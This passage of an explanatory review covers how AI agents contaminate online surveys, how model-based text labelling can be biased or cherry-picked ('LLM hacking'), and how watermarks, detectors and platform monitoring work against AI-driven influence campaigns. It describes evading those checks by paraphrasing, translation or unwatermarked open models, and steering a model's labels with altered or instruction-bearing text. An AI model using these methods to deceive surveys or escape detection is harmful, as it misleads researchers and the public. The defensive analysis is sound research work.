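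Survey platforms try to make false accounts hard to create and use. Verasight says in *Solving the "existential threat of large language models to online survey research"* (2025) that it requires an American mobile number from a paid carrier and compares members' details with public information such as the voter file. It also checks their location, limits how many surveys they take and looks for implausible changes in their answers over time. Prolific verifies identity documents.

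Identity checks at enrolment work best against one operator who invents hundreds of participants. Zhang and colleagues found that the platforms with low failure rates had enrolment procedures that seemed to prevent anyone from launching many agents. But an identity document doesn't show who is answering a given survey. A genuine member can still use a model, and someone who buys an account also gets its history.

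Dartmouth reports that Westwood believes the technology to verify human participation exists and only the will to use it is missing. Tchernichovski and Jacoby expect platforms to move towards video, eye tracking and biometric checks, because bodies are harder to fake than click patterns. They also warn that undocumented workers, political minorities and anyone else with a reason to avoid being on a register would refuse such checks. Researchers value online recruitment partly because it reaches these people, so strict verification could make a sample less representative even if it excludes more machine answers.

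### Behavioural signals

Software can also watch how someone answers. Gordon compared Prolific's detector with six other checks in the trial with five agents:

| Check | Agents caught | People correctly passed |
|---|---|---|
| Prolific's detector | 100% | 100% |
| Mouse tracking | 94% | 96% |
| reCAPTCHA score | 96% | 93% |
| Visual illusions and puzzles | 100% | 71% |
| Questions few people can answer | 47% | 69% |
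| Attention checks | 32% | 86% |
| Consistency checks | 30% | 85% |

People averaged 85 mouse movements per page, while most agents made 6 to 10. Even so, mouse tracking would be a poor basis for rejecting individual respondents when agents are rare. If 10 of 1,000 respondents were agents, it would catch about 9 of them and wrongly flag about 40 people, so roughly four in five flagged respondents would be human. The people wrongly flagged might lose their pay and their accounts.

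Independent results differ from some of these figures. *Brief Commentary* tested six visual puzzles on 526 agent runs and 1,007 people. The puzzles caught 97.1% of the agents and wrongly flagged 4.1% of the people, far fewer than the 29% in Prolific's trial. Gordon found that questions few people can answer did little better than chance, but they were the second most effective test in Zhang and colleagues' audit. Performance appears to depend on the exact questions, so researchers need to try theirs on verified people before using them.

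CloudResearch has announced a $50,000 prize for an agent that escapes detection. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology are to mix 500 people with 500 agent runs and score the detectors, without telling either side which is which. *The Bot Olympics* (Paris, 2026) still listed the first round as current in July 2026. If nobody claims the prize, that would be weak evidence of safety, because a successful fraudster might prefer to stay hidden. Published error rates from a blind test would still be valuable.

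Behavioural checks require a lot of surveillance. CloudResearch's system records mouse movements, typing and the screen, which can reveal that someone is using a translation app. Xu and Malkin told participants in the consent form that they would record typing, clicks, mouse movements and internet addresses. They recommend that other researchers log keystrokes too.

### Requests and blocked pasting

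Researchers can ask participants not to use a model. Xu and Malkin found no use of models among the 50 Prolific participants they asked to avoid them, but so few people in the comparison group had used one that chance could explain the difference. Rilla and colleagues cite an experiment in which up to 24% of crowd workers used a model even after being asked not to.

Blocking pasting makes it slower to copy answers from a chatbot. Rilla and colleagues blocked it after their pilot, and only 4.7% of the roughly 1,000 people in the main study tried to copy or paste. They also hid an instruction in white text telling participants to include the word "hazelnut" in their answers, and 16 did so. Only two of the 16 had a low reCAPTCHA score, so the hidden instruction and reCAPTCHA mostly caught different respondents. Several participants who passed every check still gave identical nonsensical answers.

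On Mechanical Turk, Xu and Malkin found that blocking pasting reduced the use of models but lowered the quality of the data. A participant who would have pasted a fluent answer may instead type a careless one. Blocking pasting also doesn't stop agents that type, or people who type out an answer from their phone.

### Matching the sample to the risk

Lin (2026), in *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research*, argues that researchers should redesign how they collect data and rely less on catching individual cheats. Lin's account of contamination covers participants who get help from AI, those who hand over the whole task, and what Rilla and colleagues call spillover, where participants behave differently because they suspect that AI is involved. For example, someone who thinks their partner in an online game is a bot may cooperate less, even if the partner is human.

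Lin thinks the risk is highest for tasks with a lot of writing and lowest in supervised settings or where a platform has vetted people's identities. Browser-based psychological experiments, such as reaction-time tasks, are an emerging weak point. Lin also notes that nobody had independently validated the platforms' countermeasures against determined attackers. An audit by Zhang and colleagues has since tested survey questions and typing checks this way, but not a panel's account monitoring.

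Lin recommends deciding which kinds of data can support which claims. For example, a researcher might try out ideas on a cheap online sample and confirm the important ones under supervision. According to *Public opinion trends in American society*, false and machine respondents are virtually absent from the face-to-face interviews of two long-running academic surveys, the American National Election Studies and the General Social Survey. Sampling home addresses also helps keep such respondents out.

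These methods cost more and take longer. Supervised video sessions offer strong verification but need far more staff time. Gordon calls a return to in-person research "extremely regressive" because its samples are usually less diverse. Westwood thinks some researchers may have to go back to student and address-based samples anyway.

Lin also asks when help from a model should count as contamination. If people now write most of their complaint letters with a chatbot, researchers studying complaint letters might want to include that help, whereas researchers studying memory would not. Researchers have to decide whether they are studying the person alone or the person with their usual tools.

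Researchers who stay online can report how much contamination their conclusion could survive, which Lin calls a contamination-aware sensitivity analysis. Suppose a share q of respondents support a policy, and up to a share f of all responses may come from machines. The true share s among the people then lies between

(q − f)/(1 − f) and q/(1 − f).

If 52% of respondents support a policy and up to 6% may be machines, support among people could be anywhere from 48.9% to 55.3%, before allowing for sampling error. The lower limit assumes that every machine supported the policy, and the upper limit that none did. Because the range extends below 50%, the survey can't establish that a majority of people are in favour. With 80% support, the range would be 78.7% to 85.1%, which is a clear majority even at the lower limit.

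## Text annotation and the conclusions drawn from it

A study of online texts can reach a wrong conclusion even if people wrote all the texts. To count the opinions in a collection of posts, researchers first have to label the posts, and many now use a language model to do this. Recent models agree with human coders about as well as the coders agree with each other, but labeling errors that look small can still produce a wrong conclusion. A researcher who tries enough models and prompts can also often get the conclusion they want.

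### From a category to an estimate

Suppose a political scientist has 50,000 posts about a carbon tax and wants to know whether younger people oppose it more often than older people. The project starts with a codebook, the written rules for what counts as opposition, including whether "fine, but not at this price" does. The researcher then chooses a model, writes a prompt containing the rules, tests it on a few posts, labels the rest and compares the two age groups. Each of these choices can change the published result, which is a difference between two percentages.

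Vague rules cause trouble for people and models alike. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, took one category from each of 14 published political science studies and drew 100 texts per study. The three of them, all PhD students, labelled the texts separately, as did 13 models released between May 2024 and April 2026. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

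α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance).

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In the seven studies with the higher human agreement, alpha averaged 0.61 among the humans and ranged from 0.47 to 0.64 between humans and models, leaving out the oldest model. In the other seven, it was 0.28 among the humans and 0.29 to 0.44 between humans and models. On "emotive rhetoric", the three humans agreed no more than chance would predict.

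The models also disagreed most about the texts that divided the humans. One study's codebook was too vague, and a clearer version raised human agreement from about 0.27 to 0.64. Most of the recent models improved too, although two small ones did worse with the longer instructions. The human benchmark is probably low, because the coders skipped the training and discussion that a real project would include.

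### How wrong labels become wrong findings

Labelling errors distort a measured share in the same way as errors in detecting model-written text. Let h be the share of opposing posts that the model labels correctly, and e the share of other posts that it wrongly labels as opposing. If h and e are the same for both age groups, the measured difference between the groups is the true difference multiplied by (h − e). With h at 90% and e at 10%, a true difference of 10 percentage points shrinks to 8, so the researcher is more likely to miss it.

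Errors that differ between the groups are worse, because they can produce a difference where none exists. Suppose a model labels 1,000 posts from each group, and 40% of each group's posts oppose the tax. The model detects 90% of the older people's opposition but only 70% of the younger people's, because younger people are more often sarcastic. Even if it makes no other mistakes, and so labels 92% of the posts correctly, the results will show 36% opposition among older people and 28% among younger people. This false difference of 8 points is statistically significant, and collecting more posts only makes it look more certain. *Prompt Selection Matters* (2024) gives a similar example, in which a model's only errors are labelling Republican tweets as Democratic.

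The errors depend on the model and the task. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) scored three open models on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that is high only when a model finds most of the right texts and flags few wrong ones. With a neutral prompt, the model that was best at recognising irony (0.80) was worst at recognising positions on abortion (0.47), so a good score on one task is weak evidence that a model will do well on another.

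### How often the conclusion changes

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, tested how often such errors alter a study's result. They took 37 labelling tasks from 21 data sets, including party manifestos, tweets and news articles, and had 18 models do each task with five to seven prompts. They used the resulting 13 million labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos take right-wing economic positions more often than Labour ones. For each, they compared the result from the model's labels with the result from human labels.

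| Error | How the results differ | GPT-4o | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| False finding | Only the model's labels give a significant difference | 26.3% | 25.8% |
| Missed finding | Only the human labels give a significant difference | 31.7% | 59.1% |
| Reversed finding | Both are significant, in opposite directions | 4.3% | 15.7% |
| Combined risk | | 31.2% | 50.3% |

The combined risk is the sum of the three error rates divided by two, which gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a significant difference in the human labels. The paper's headline figure of 31% is the combined risk for the best models. It is not the share of published findings that are wrong, which would depend on how many of the hypotheses researchers test are true. Random labels would have a combined risk of about 53%, and the smallest models did little better.

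GPT-4o is far more capable than Llama-3.2-1B, yet it produced false findings just as often, though it missed or reversed fewer real effects. Its combined risk of these errors varied greatly by task, from 2% for recognising humour to over 50% on some others. High accuracy lowered the risk but did not eliminate it. When GPT-4o judged whether tweets were relevant to a topic, the risk was still 16% despite a weighted F1 of 0.96. Even when it found a real effect in the right direction, its estimate of the effect's size was off by about 40% on average.

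Some of these errors are less serious than they sound, because two similar estimates can fall on opposite sides of the significance threshold. Baumann and colleagues found that when Llama-3.1-70B, one of the best models tested, led to a wrong conclusion, its estimate differed significantly from the human one in 60.5% of cases. For false findings alone, the figure was only 42.5%.

In the blog post *Language Model Hacking*, Dallas Card objects that the study treats human labels as the truth, although a good model may be more reliable than some of the annotators. Card also questions the hypotheses, because just over half came from automatic splits of the data, for example by text length or by whether a text contained a certain word, and such features can influence a model's label. Card would have liked more use of random splits, where no true difference exists. But a random split would make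 almost any model look safe. The model's errors could not differ systematically between the two halves, so false findings would occur only about 5% of the time, however bad the labels were. The risk of false findings rises when the groups write differently, as political parties and generations do.

Nakamura and colleagues found that models agreed less with people where people agreed less with each other, while Baumann and colleagues found no link between human agreement and the risk of a wrong conclusion. These results seem to conflict, but Baumann's team had first removed the texts on which annotators disagreed, which left an average alpha of 0.91 and little variation to study. The teams also measured different things, and a model can match human coders on most individual texts while still making errors that favour one group.

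Baumann and colleagues tested no models newer than the GPT-4o and Qwen3 generation, and current models may well miss fewer effects. But false findings were about as common with the best model as with the worst, so using a newer model is not a sufficient safeguard. Many researchers have no other safeguard. The team's literature review included 85 papers that recommended models for labelling, and 48 of them did not address validating those models.

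### Choosing a result on purpose

The errors described so far are accidents that can happen to a researcher who picks one reasonable model and prompt. A dishonest researcher can instead try many combinations and publish the one that gives the desired result. Baumann and colleagues calculated the share of hypotheses for which at least one of their combinations produced a given wrong result:

| Wrong result | Any of 18 models | Only the 7 best models | 7 best models, same result with two prompts |
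|---|---|---|---|
| False finding | 94% | 70% | 59% |
| Real effect hidden | 98% | 68% | 61% |
| Real effect reversed | 68% | 20% | 13% |

Much of this comes from the number of attempts. Seven models with five prompts each give 35 combinations. If these were 35 independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false finding, the chance of at least one would be

1 − 0.95³⁵ ≈ 83%.

The comparison is rough because labels for the same texts are not independent. But it shows why a single significant result is weak evidence when readers don't know how many combinations the researcher tried.

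Trying more models and prompts is cheap. Baumann's team spent about $520 labelling all 145,277 texts with GPT-4o and its smaller version, using several prompts and asking for confidence ratings. Rewording the prompt can be enough to change a result, since the best and worst prompts for a model differed by more than 10 points of F1 on average. Hiding an effect can be as useful as inventing one, for instance to a company that would prefer not to find a rise in hate speech on its platform.

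Baumann and colleagues showed that this selection is possible, but did not show that researchers commonly do it. They named it "LLM hacking" after p-hacking, which means trying different analyses until one gives a significant result. They consider the two different because LLM hacking changes the data, while Card considers LLM hacking a special case of p-hacking with many more options. Readers of a published paper cannot tell whether its author picked the prompt honestly or chose it from a hundred.

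### Texts that steer the label

The writer of a text can also try to influence its label. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) examines small changes that preserve a sentence's meaning but cause a model to misclassify it. Researchers use such changes to test how robust a classifier is, but someone else could use them to keep hostile posts out of a count or to make the public response to a policy look friendlier than it was. In principle, a post could also contain an instruction to the model, similar to the hidden instructions survey researchers use to catch AI agents.

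This manipulation makes the model mislabel posts that a person reading for meaning would usually label correctly. By contrast, the model may correctly label posts from false accounts that flood a discussion. Comparing the model's labels with human ones can therefore expose the manipulation if it is common enough. If 2% of the 50,000 carbon tax posts contained such changes, a random sample of 500 would include about 10, which could easily pass for ordinary errors.

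### Correcting with a random human sample

Researchers can do more with a human-labelled sample than check for errors. They can use it to correct the estimate:

corrected share = model share over all texts + (human share − model share) in the sample.

Suppose the model labels 30% of all 50,000 posts as opposed to the carbon tax. In a random sample of 500, it labels 31% as opposed, but human coders label only 26%. The model appears to overstate opposition by 5 points, so the corrected share is

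30 + (26 − 31) = 25%.

The calculation is equivalent to 26 + (30 − 31). It starts from the human figure for the sample and subtracts one point because, judging by the model's labels, the sample contains slightly more opposition than the full collection.

The correction adds uncertainty. The model has labelled every post, so its 30% has no sampling error, but the 5-point difference comes from only 500 posts. The standard error of that difference is

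√[(d − b²) / n],

where d is the share of posts on which the humans and the model disagree, b is the difference between their overall shares, and n is the sample size. If they disagree on 11% of posts, the standard error is about 1.5 points, and the 95% interval for the corrected share runs from about 22% to 28%. That is much less precise than the uncorrected 30% appears to be, but the uncorrected figure is precise about the wrong value.

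The 500 human labels alone would give 26%, plus or minus 3.8 points. The correction narrows the margin to 2.9 points, which would otherwise take about 900 human labels. If the humans and the model disagreed on 25% of posts, however, the margin would grow to 4.4 points, and the researcher would do better without the model. In this example, the model stops helping when disagreement reaches just under 20%. For a category that covers only 5% of texts, it stops helping at about 5%, so even a model that matches humans 95% of the time would not narrow the margin.

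Two well-known methods extend this idea to regressions and other analyses. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) estimates the result from the model's labels and then subtracts the bias measured in the human sample. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) describes it as a modern form of a correction that has long existed in survey statistics. Design-based supervised learning (DSL) gives each text an adjusted label,

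ỹ = g + (r/π)(y − g),

where g is a prediction based on the model's label and other information, y is the human label, r is 1 if a person labelled the text and 0 if not, and π is the text's chance of selection for human labelling. In the carbon tax example, π is 500/50,000, or 0.01, so each human correction counts 100 times because it also represents 99 posts that nobody read. Researchers can sample some kinds of text more heavily than others as long as they know π for each text. If they check only the posts that happen to catch their eye, the correction no longer works.

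Researchers can also make better use of the model's output by keeping its probabilities for all the labels, not just the most likely label. The probabilities distinguish a post that is 55% likely to express opposition from one that is 99% likely to. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) finds that keeping them affects how precise the corrected result is.

### When the human labels are unreliable

These corrections assume that people provided the human labels. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023) estimated, based on keystroke records and a classifier for model-written text, that 33–46% of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk used a model to summarise research abstracts. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023) put the share at around 30% on a similar task. Asking workers not to use models and making it harder, for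 example by blocking copying and pasting, cut this share by about half.

Both studies are now old and concern writing rather than labelling. Using a chatbot saves workers less time on labelling than on writing. The more recent survey figures from Prolific and Mechanical Turk differ widely, and they don't show how many labels come from models either.

If workers copy their labels from the model the researcher is checking, the correction shrinks. If 40% of the human labels in the carbon tax sample were copied from the model, the apparent human share would rise from 26% to 28%, and the corrected estimate from 25% to 27%. If all of them were copied, the researcher would find no bias.

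Detectors of AI-written text are little use for annotation, because a click on "opposes" contains no writing style. In *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) instead look for agreement between workers that a model's labels can't explain. If two workers have read a text carefully, they should sometimes agree with each other and disagree with the model. If their agreement disappears once the researcher accounts for the model's labels, they may have added nothing of their own.

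Honest annotators also make mistakes. In Nakamura and colleagues' study, 165 crowd workers agreed with the three PhD students considerably less than recent models did. *Correcting Toward the Wrong Target* warns that low human reliability makes correction difficult, and treats both human and model labels as imperfect measurements. If the coders in the carbon tax example had missed sarcastic opposition that the model labelled correctly, correcting the estimate from 30% to 25% would have made it less accurate.

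For texts with no clear right answer, Nakamura and colleagues propose reporting a range. If 22% of posts clearly oppose a tax and another 6% are ambiguous, opposition lies between 22% and 28%. Disagreement among several models helps to find the ambiguous posts, though people should check a random sample of both these and the rest. For cases without reliable human labels, Hansen (2026), in *Validating Large Language Model Annotations*, proposes testing whether a model can reconstruct a passage from its labels without losing the meaning. Success would suggest that the labels contain relevant information but would not show how far off the resulting percentages are.

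### Are 100 human labels better than a correction?

Baumann and colleagues concluded that 100 human labels control false findings better than 100,000 labels from a model. False findings occurred about 10% of the time with only 100 human labels, compared with 30–38% with uncorrected model labels. This is a strong argument against using uncorrected labels, but a weaker one against using corrected labels. In one correction method, confidence-driven inference, people label the texts that the model probably got wrong, and the method adjusts how much weight the model's labels receive. Also with 100 human labels, it reduced false findings to the intended 5%.

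A low rate of false findings is also easy to achieve with a small sample, because small samples rarely produce statistically significant results. Suppose 40% of younger people's posts and 30% of older people's oppose the carbon tax, and people label 50 posts from each group. The measured difference would have to reach about 19 points to be significant, so the researcher would detect the real 10-point difference less than one time in five.

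A more serious challenge is that using 1,000 human labels alone gave a combined risk of about 20%, lower on average than any method involving a model. The corrections reduced false findings but raised the rate of missed real effects by up to 60 percentage points compared with uncorrected labels.

Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues (2025) reached a more favourable view in *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates*. They compared PPI, DSL and human labels alone on four data sets, measuring how close each came to the result from labelling every text by hand. On average, both corrections came closer than human labels alone. DSL usually did best, but on a data set about misinformation it did worse than human labels alone, for reasons the researchers could not identify. The comparison started at 200 human labels because the corrections were unstable with fewer.

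*Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023), which introduced DSL, reported low bias and roughly accurate confidence intervals on 18 social science tasks. According to *Can Large Language Models Transform Computational Social Science?* (2023), DSL's intervals contained the true value more than 86% of the time with as few as 25 human labels. But accurate intervals can still be too wide to be useful. Card quotes a study by Eddie Yang and colleagues that found DSL usually needs about 800 to 1,000 human labels before it helps. Card found this surprising and suspects that a few bad cases may distort the averages in Baumann's study.

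The break-even calculation may explain this. A correction improves on human labels only if the model disagrees with people rarely enough, and this condition is strict for rare categories. Many of the categories must have been rare, because Baumann and colleagues split tasks with as many as 48 categories into separate yes-or-no questions. DSL uses the human labels to estimate how much weight to give the model's labels, but 100 human labels include only about five examples of a category that covers 5% of texts.

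A researcher can therefore decide case by case, starting with a pilot of a few hundred human labels. The pilot shows how often the model disagrees with people, and the formula then indicates whether correcting the model's labels would give a more precise estimate than collecting more human ones. Using the model's labels uncorrected is the hardest choice to defend. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025) likewise argue in *Large Language Models* that a model's output alone is not enough for a valid estimate.

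### Fixed prompts, many configurations and saved models

To prevent deliberate selection, researchers can preregister the model, prompt, settings and statistical test by publicly recording them before labelling the data. They can develop the prompt beforehand on a separate set of posts, judging it by how well the resulting labels match human labels, without looking at the difference between age groups. Preregistration does not prevent accidental false findings. A researcher who had committed to GPT-4o in advance would still have faced the 26% rate of false findings in Baumann's study.

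Multiverse analysis, which reports results from many models and prompts, shows how much the results depend on these choices. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, points out that ordinary confidence intervals leave out this variation and that the problem gets worse with more data. With 50,000 posts, the usual margin of error around an estimate of 30% is 0.4 percentage points. If five reasonable prompts gave 26%, 28%, 30%, 31% and 35%, the choice of prompt would affect the estimate far more than sampling error would.

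*Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026) reanalysed a published study this way, using preregistered choices. Larger language models did not perform better, and some produced text that the researchers could not turn into labels. An older, simpler type of classifier would probably have led to the same conclusions as the original study.

Card doubts that anyone can list all the reasonable configurations, and running them may be expensive. A researcher could also include weak models to make an unwelcome result look fragile. Even models that agree may be wrong, since they may all miss the same sarcasm, so a human-labelled sample is still necessary to detect shared errors. Steps other than labelling also leave room for choice. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) found that AI analysts given identical data reached different but defensible conclusions.

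Other researchers can repeat the labelling only if the model still exists. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) warns that companies may change their online models without notice, and recommends recording the model version and the full prompt. A record doesn't help once the company has withdrawn the model, so *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) argues for open-weight models, which researchers can download and keep. Researchers need not lose much accuracy by using them, since open models performed about as well as the leading commercial ones in Nakamura and colleagues' tests. *To Err Is Human; To Annotate, SILICON?* (2024) recommends that researchers who prefer a commercial model also run an open one on the same task to see whether the two perform measurably differently.

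A saved model can still give different answers if it picks its words at random. *Computational emotion analysis with multimodal LLMs* (2025) describes how to avoid this by recording the exact model revision and the software, running the model on local hardware, and always taking the most probable next token. The study did not use that last setting for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, so their labels could still vary. A model that gives the same answers every time also repeats its mistakes, but if researchers archive the human labels along with the model, others can measure those mistakes and test a better model on the same texts.

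## Disclosure, provenance marks and monitoring

Researchers can correct wrong labels, but only AI developers, platforms or governments can change who writes the posts. In *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) sort possible defences by which of a propagandist's needs they target: a capable model, access to it, a way to spread its text, or readers who believe it. They expect these defences to supplement older ones, not replace them, because propaganda worked long before language models existed.

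### Building models whose text is detectable

Developers can watermark a model's text with a provenance mark that software can detect but readers can't see. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes a simple version. Before the model picks each token, the program uses the previous token to divide the vocabulary at random into "green" and "red" tokens, and slightly raises the scores of the green ones. The model then picks green tokens more often when many words would do, but still picks the only word that fits, such as "Obama" after "Barack", whatever its colour.

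A detector that knows the rule can recreate the lists and count the green tokens. If a share γ of the vocabulary is green, a human text of T tokens should contain about γT green tokens by chance. For an actual count of G, the test statistic is

z = (G − γT) / √[Tγ(1 − γ)].

In one example, a quarter of the vocabulary was green, so a 36-token passage should have contained about 9 green tokens. It contained 28, which gives

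z = (28 − 9) / √(36 × 0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 7.3.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest treating text with a z-score above 4 as watermarked. In theory, this wrongly flags about 3 human texts in 100,000. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports that the z-score produces more false alarms in practice because it relies on an approximation. For a 36-token text, an exact calculation gives about 9 in 100,000. Repetition can also cause false alarms, since a repeated phrase scores the same way each time. A detector can avoid this by counting each phrase only once.

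Claude's watermark is a version of SynthID-Text, a method from Google DeepMind. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that a random number normally chooses between two equally good words, and the watermark replaces that number with one computed from a secret key and the preceding words. Anthropic compares this to playing Monopoly with the digits of pi instead of a die. The moves look just as random, but someone who knows pi can recognise the game afterwards. By early December 2026, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed text watermarks for Claude models as far back as Opus 3, although the watermarks are less reliable on six older models under some settings.

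Goldstein and colleagues also discuss other changes at this stage. Developers could make models more truthful, but a propagandist can do a lot with true statements. Someone could also plant altered text across the web so that models trained on it would write in a recognisable way. A similar method has worked for images, but nobody knows whether it would work for text, and it would mean secretly filling the internet with altered material. Governments could restrict data collection or computer chips, but this would considerably burden everyone else who uses them.

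### Why watermarks miss text

A watermark that is obvious in an essay can be undetectable in a one-line comment, which contains too few word choices. Kirchenbauer and colleagues generated 200-token passages with half the vocabulary green, and about 80% of the tokens came out green. At that rate, z is roughly 0.6 × √T, or 8.5 for 200 tokens but only 3 for 25. The test caught 98.4% of the 200-token passages. In most of those it missed, the model had little choice of words, for instance because it was repeating a memorised text.

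Paraphrasing weakens the signal further. In this scheme, the colour of each token depends on the one before it, so changing one word can affect how two tokens are counted. If a share k of neighbouring pairs survives a rewrite, the expected z falls to k times its original value. A 200-token passage would score about 4.2 if half its pairs survived and 2.1 if a quarter did. Translation by another program replaces every word, so none of the original pairs survive.

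Openly downloadable models are a bigger gap, because whoever runs one controls the word selection and can leave out the watermark. Researchers have found ways to train a watermark into a model's weights, but an operator could still choose a model without one. Goldstein and colleagues conclude that detectable models would help much more if nearly all developers made them.

A detected watermark also doesn't establish who wrote a text. Stan (2026), in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks*, objects that Claude's watermark can flag text the model only proofread. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reports that Anthropic itself warned of this. The risk is probably small for light corrections. Suppose Claude changes 20 tokens in a 400-token email, and all 20 are green in a scheme where half the vocabulary is green. The email should then contain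 about 210 green tokens instead of 200, which gives a z-score of only 1. A thorough rewrite or a translation by Claude would score much higher, even though the ideas were the user's.

Each company's detector recognises only that company's watermark. Anthropic offers its detector in a private preview to groups such as regulators, journalists, fact-checkers and independent researchers. A researcher checking 50,000 posts would need similar access from every major provider, and negative results from all of them still wouldn't prove that people wrote the posts.

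Outsiders without the key can hardly tell whether a model has a watermark. In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) applied a published test to Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic says is watermarked, and found no sign of a watermark in ten configurations. In a redesigned test, the model's word choices depended strongly on the preceding digits. It scored 0.57, while two Claude models then listed as unmarked scored 0.07 and 0.12. But Fable had refused 44% of the requests, and more often for some digits than others, which broke the rules Desyatirikov had set in advance. An open model with no watermark also scored 0.59 on a similar test. When Anthropic later added watermarks to the two other Claude models, one of them developed a shift in word choice of about the same size without refusing any requests, which suggests that the original signal was real.

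### Detectors without a key

Commercial detectors such as Pangram look for words and sentence patterns typical of models, and don't need a watermark key. In 2023, Goldstein and colleagues considered the available tools too unreliable for platforms to act on and unusable on single posts. Pangram has since done far better on text from prompted models, but in the test of literary imitation it missed nearly all the text from fine-tuned models.

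False accusations depend on the share of human texts that a detector flags by mistake. Even a low rate adds up for people who write a lot. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 1% of human comments and someone posts 200 comments a year. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false accusation is

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%.

At the watermark's theoretical false positive rate of 3 in 100,000, someone with 200 comments would have a 0.6% chance of being wrongly flagged at least once, if errors were independent. But a detector's errors probably cluster, because it relies on style and a person's style tends to stay the same. Most people might then never be flagged, while someone who naturally writes like a chatbot is flagged repeatedly. Checking more of that person's comments would make the false accusation look better supported.

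Watermark detection still produces false alarms at the scale of a platform. If people write 10 million posts a day, a false positive rate of 3 in 100,000 wrongly flags 300 of them daily. Schroeder and colleagues add that people may call their opponents bots to discredit them. A flag on a single post is a reason to look at the account more closely, but it is too weak to justify a ban by itself.

### Controlling access to models

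A company that keeps its model on its own servers can decide who uses it and for what. Goldstein and colleagues list several options: asking customers to state their purpose, admitting only trusted institutions, limiting how much text each user can generate, and blocking certain requests. Companies also need to protect the model from theft, since someone with a stolen copy can ignore these restrictions.

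Strict rules drive away customers, who can move to a competitor with looser ones. Goldstein and colleagues call this a collective action problem because everyone would be safer if all providers were strict, but each provider has a reason not to be. Vetting customers also has limits, because many campaigns hire marketing firms that have ordinary uses for a model. When ChatGPT refused to help plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, the operators apparently went ahead without it.

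Access rules matter less as downloadable models improve, because no company can withdraw a model that people already have. The rules could still make manipulation harder if the best restricted models persuade much better than the best open ones. But in the earlier persuasion experiments, a small open model became about as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o once another model chose among its replies, which gives some reason to doubt that the gap is large. Tight restrictions also give a few companies much power over who may use the technology.

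### Monitoring by providers and platforms

Model providers can see prompts and drafts, while platforms can see accounts, posts and reactions. Goldstein and colleagues propose combining this information. A provider would store its model's outputs and compare them with suspicious posts sent by a platform. If a post matched, the provider could look up what else the same customer had generated. The platform could then search for accounts that had posted that text, so one suspicious comment might lead to a network of fifty accounts.

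Exact matching fails once someone edits the text. A single near match is weaker evidence, but a few hundred from one customer would be hard to explain by chance. Monitoring can't cover encrypted chats, platforms that refuse to cooperate, or models that people run on their own computers. It also requires the provider to keep the writing of many innocent customers. But it puts off fewer customers than vetting them in advance, and operators struggle to evade a check whose details they don't know.

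Platforms can also look for coordination without knowing who wrote the text. The idea is to find accounts that behave too similarly to be independent. Suppose a forum has 1,000 discussions in a month, and two accounts each comment in 20 of them. If they chose at random, they would share on average

20 × 20 / 1,000 = 0.4 discussions.

The probability that two accounts would share five or more discussions by chance is only about 2 in 100,000. But 10,000 accounts make about 50 million pairs, and around 1,200 would share that many by chance. Eight shared discussions would be much better evidence, because chance alone would probably not produce even one such pair.

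This calculation wrongly assumes that people choose discussions at random. Members of a cycling club, for example, will all join the same discussions about bus lanes. Schroeder and colleagues expect operators to imitate genuine campaigns like this, so they think detectors will need constant updating. In their view, the realistic aim is to make false accounts more expensive and easier to discover, since no detector will stop all of them.

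Platforms have mixed incentives to look for false accounts, because these accounts increase the activity figures that advertising income depends on. Users also can't easily punish a platform for bots they don't notice. Schroeder and colleagues therefore want continuous monitoring with public audits, access for independent researchers, prompt notice when a platform flags an account, and a way to contest mistakes. App stores and advertising markets could exclude platforms that refuse these measures.

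### The AI Influence Observatory

Because each company sees only part of a campaign, Schroeder and colleagues propose an AI Influence Observatory, a network of universities, non-governmental organisations and international bodies that would collect evidence in a common format. Companies would contribute narrowly defined data in a form that protects users' privacy, and approved researchers could analyse them in a secure environment. Journalists and whistleblowers would supply other evidence. An impartial body could investigate serious cross-border cases and publish its findings, but national regulators would decide on any punishment.

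A common format would make the companies' threat reports easier to compare. But the observatory would still depend on the companies for much of its data, and it could only investigate activity that somebody had already noticed.

Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge the political risks of their monitoring proposal. Governments could use badly written monitoring rules to punish platforms they dislike. Officials might also have little interest in fair rules, because domestic politicians are often among the most prolific sources of manipulation. Schroeder and colleagues worry most about their own suggestion of using official AI accounts to answer false campaigns, because a government could use such accounts to drown out critics or stay in office. They would allow these accounts only with clear labels, independent oversight and public criteria for what counts as a manipulative campaign.

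Monitoring behaviour instead of opinions reduces this danger, since nobody has to decide which claims are true. It doesn't remove the danger, because someone still has to decide how much coordination is suspicious, and protest movements also coordinate.

### Proving that an account belongs to a person

Platforms could also ask for evidence that a person is behind each account. This proof of personhood ranges from a puzzle at registration to a live video, a fingerprint or an identity document. Survey companies already use several of these checks on their paid members, but public forums have less money for them and more users with reasons to stay anonymous.

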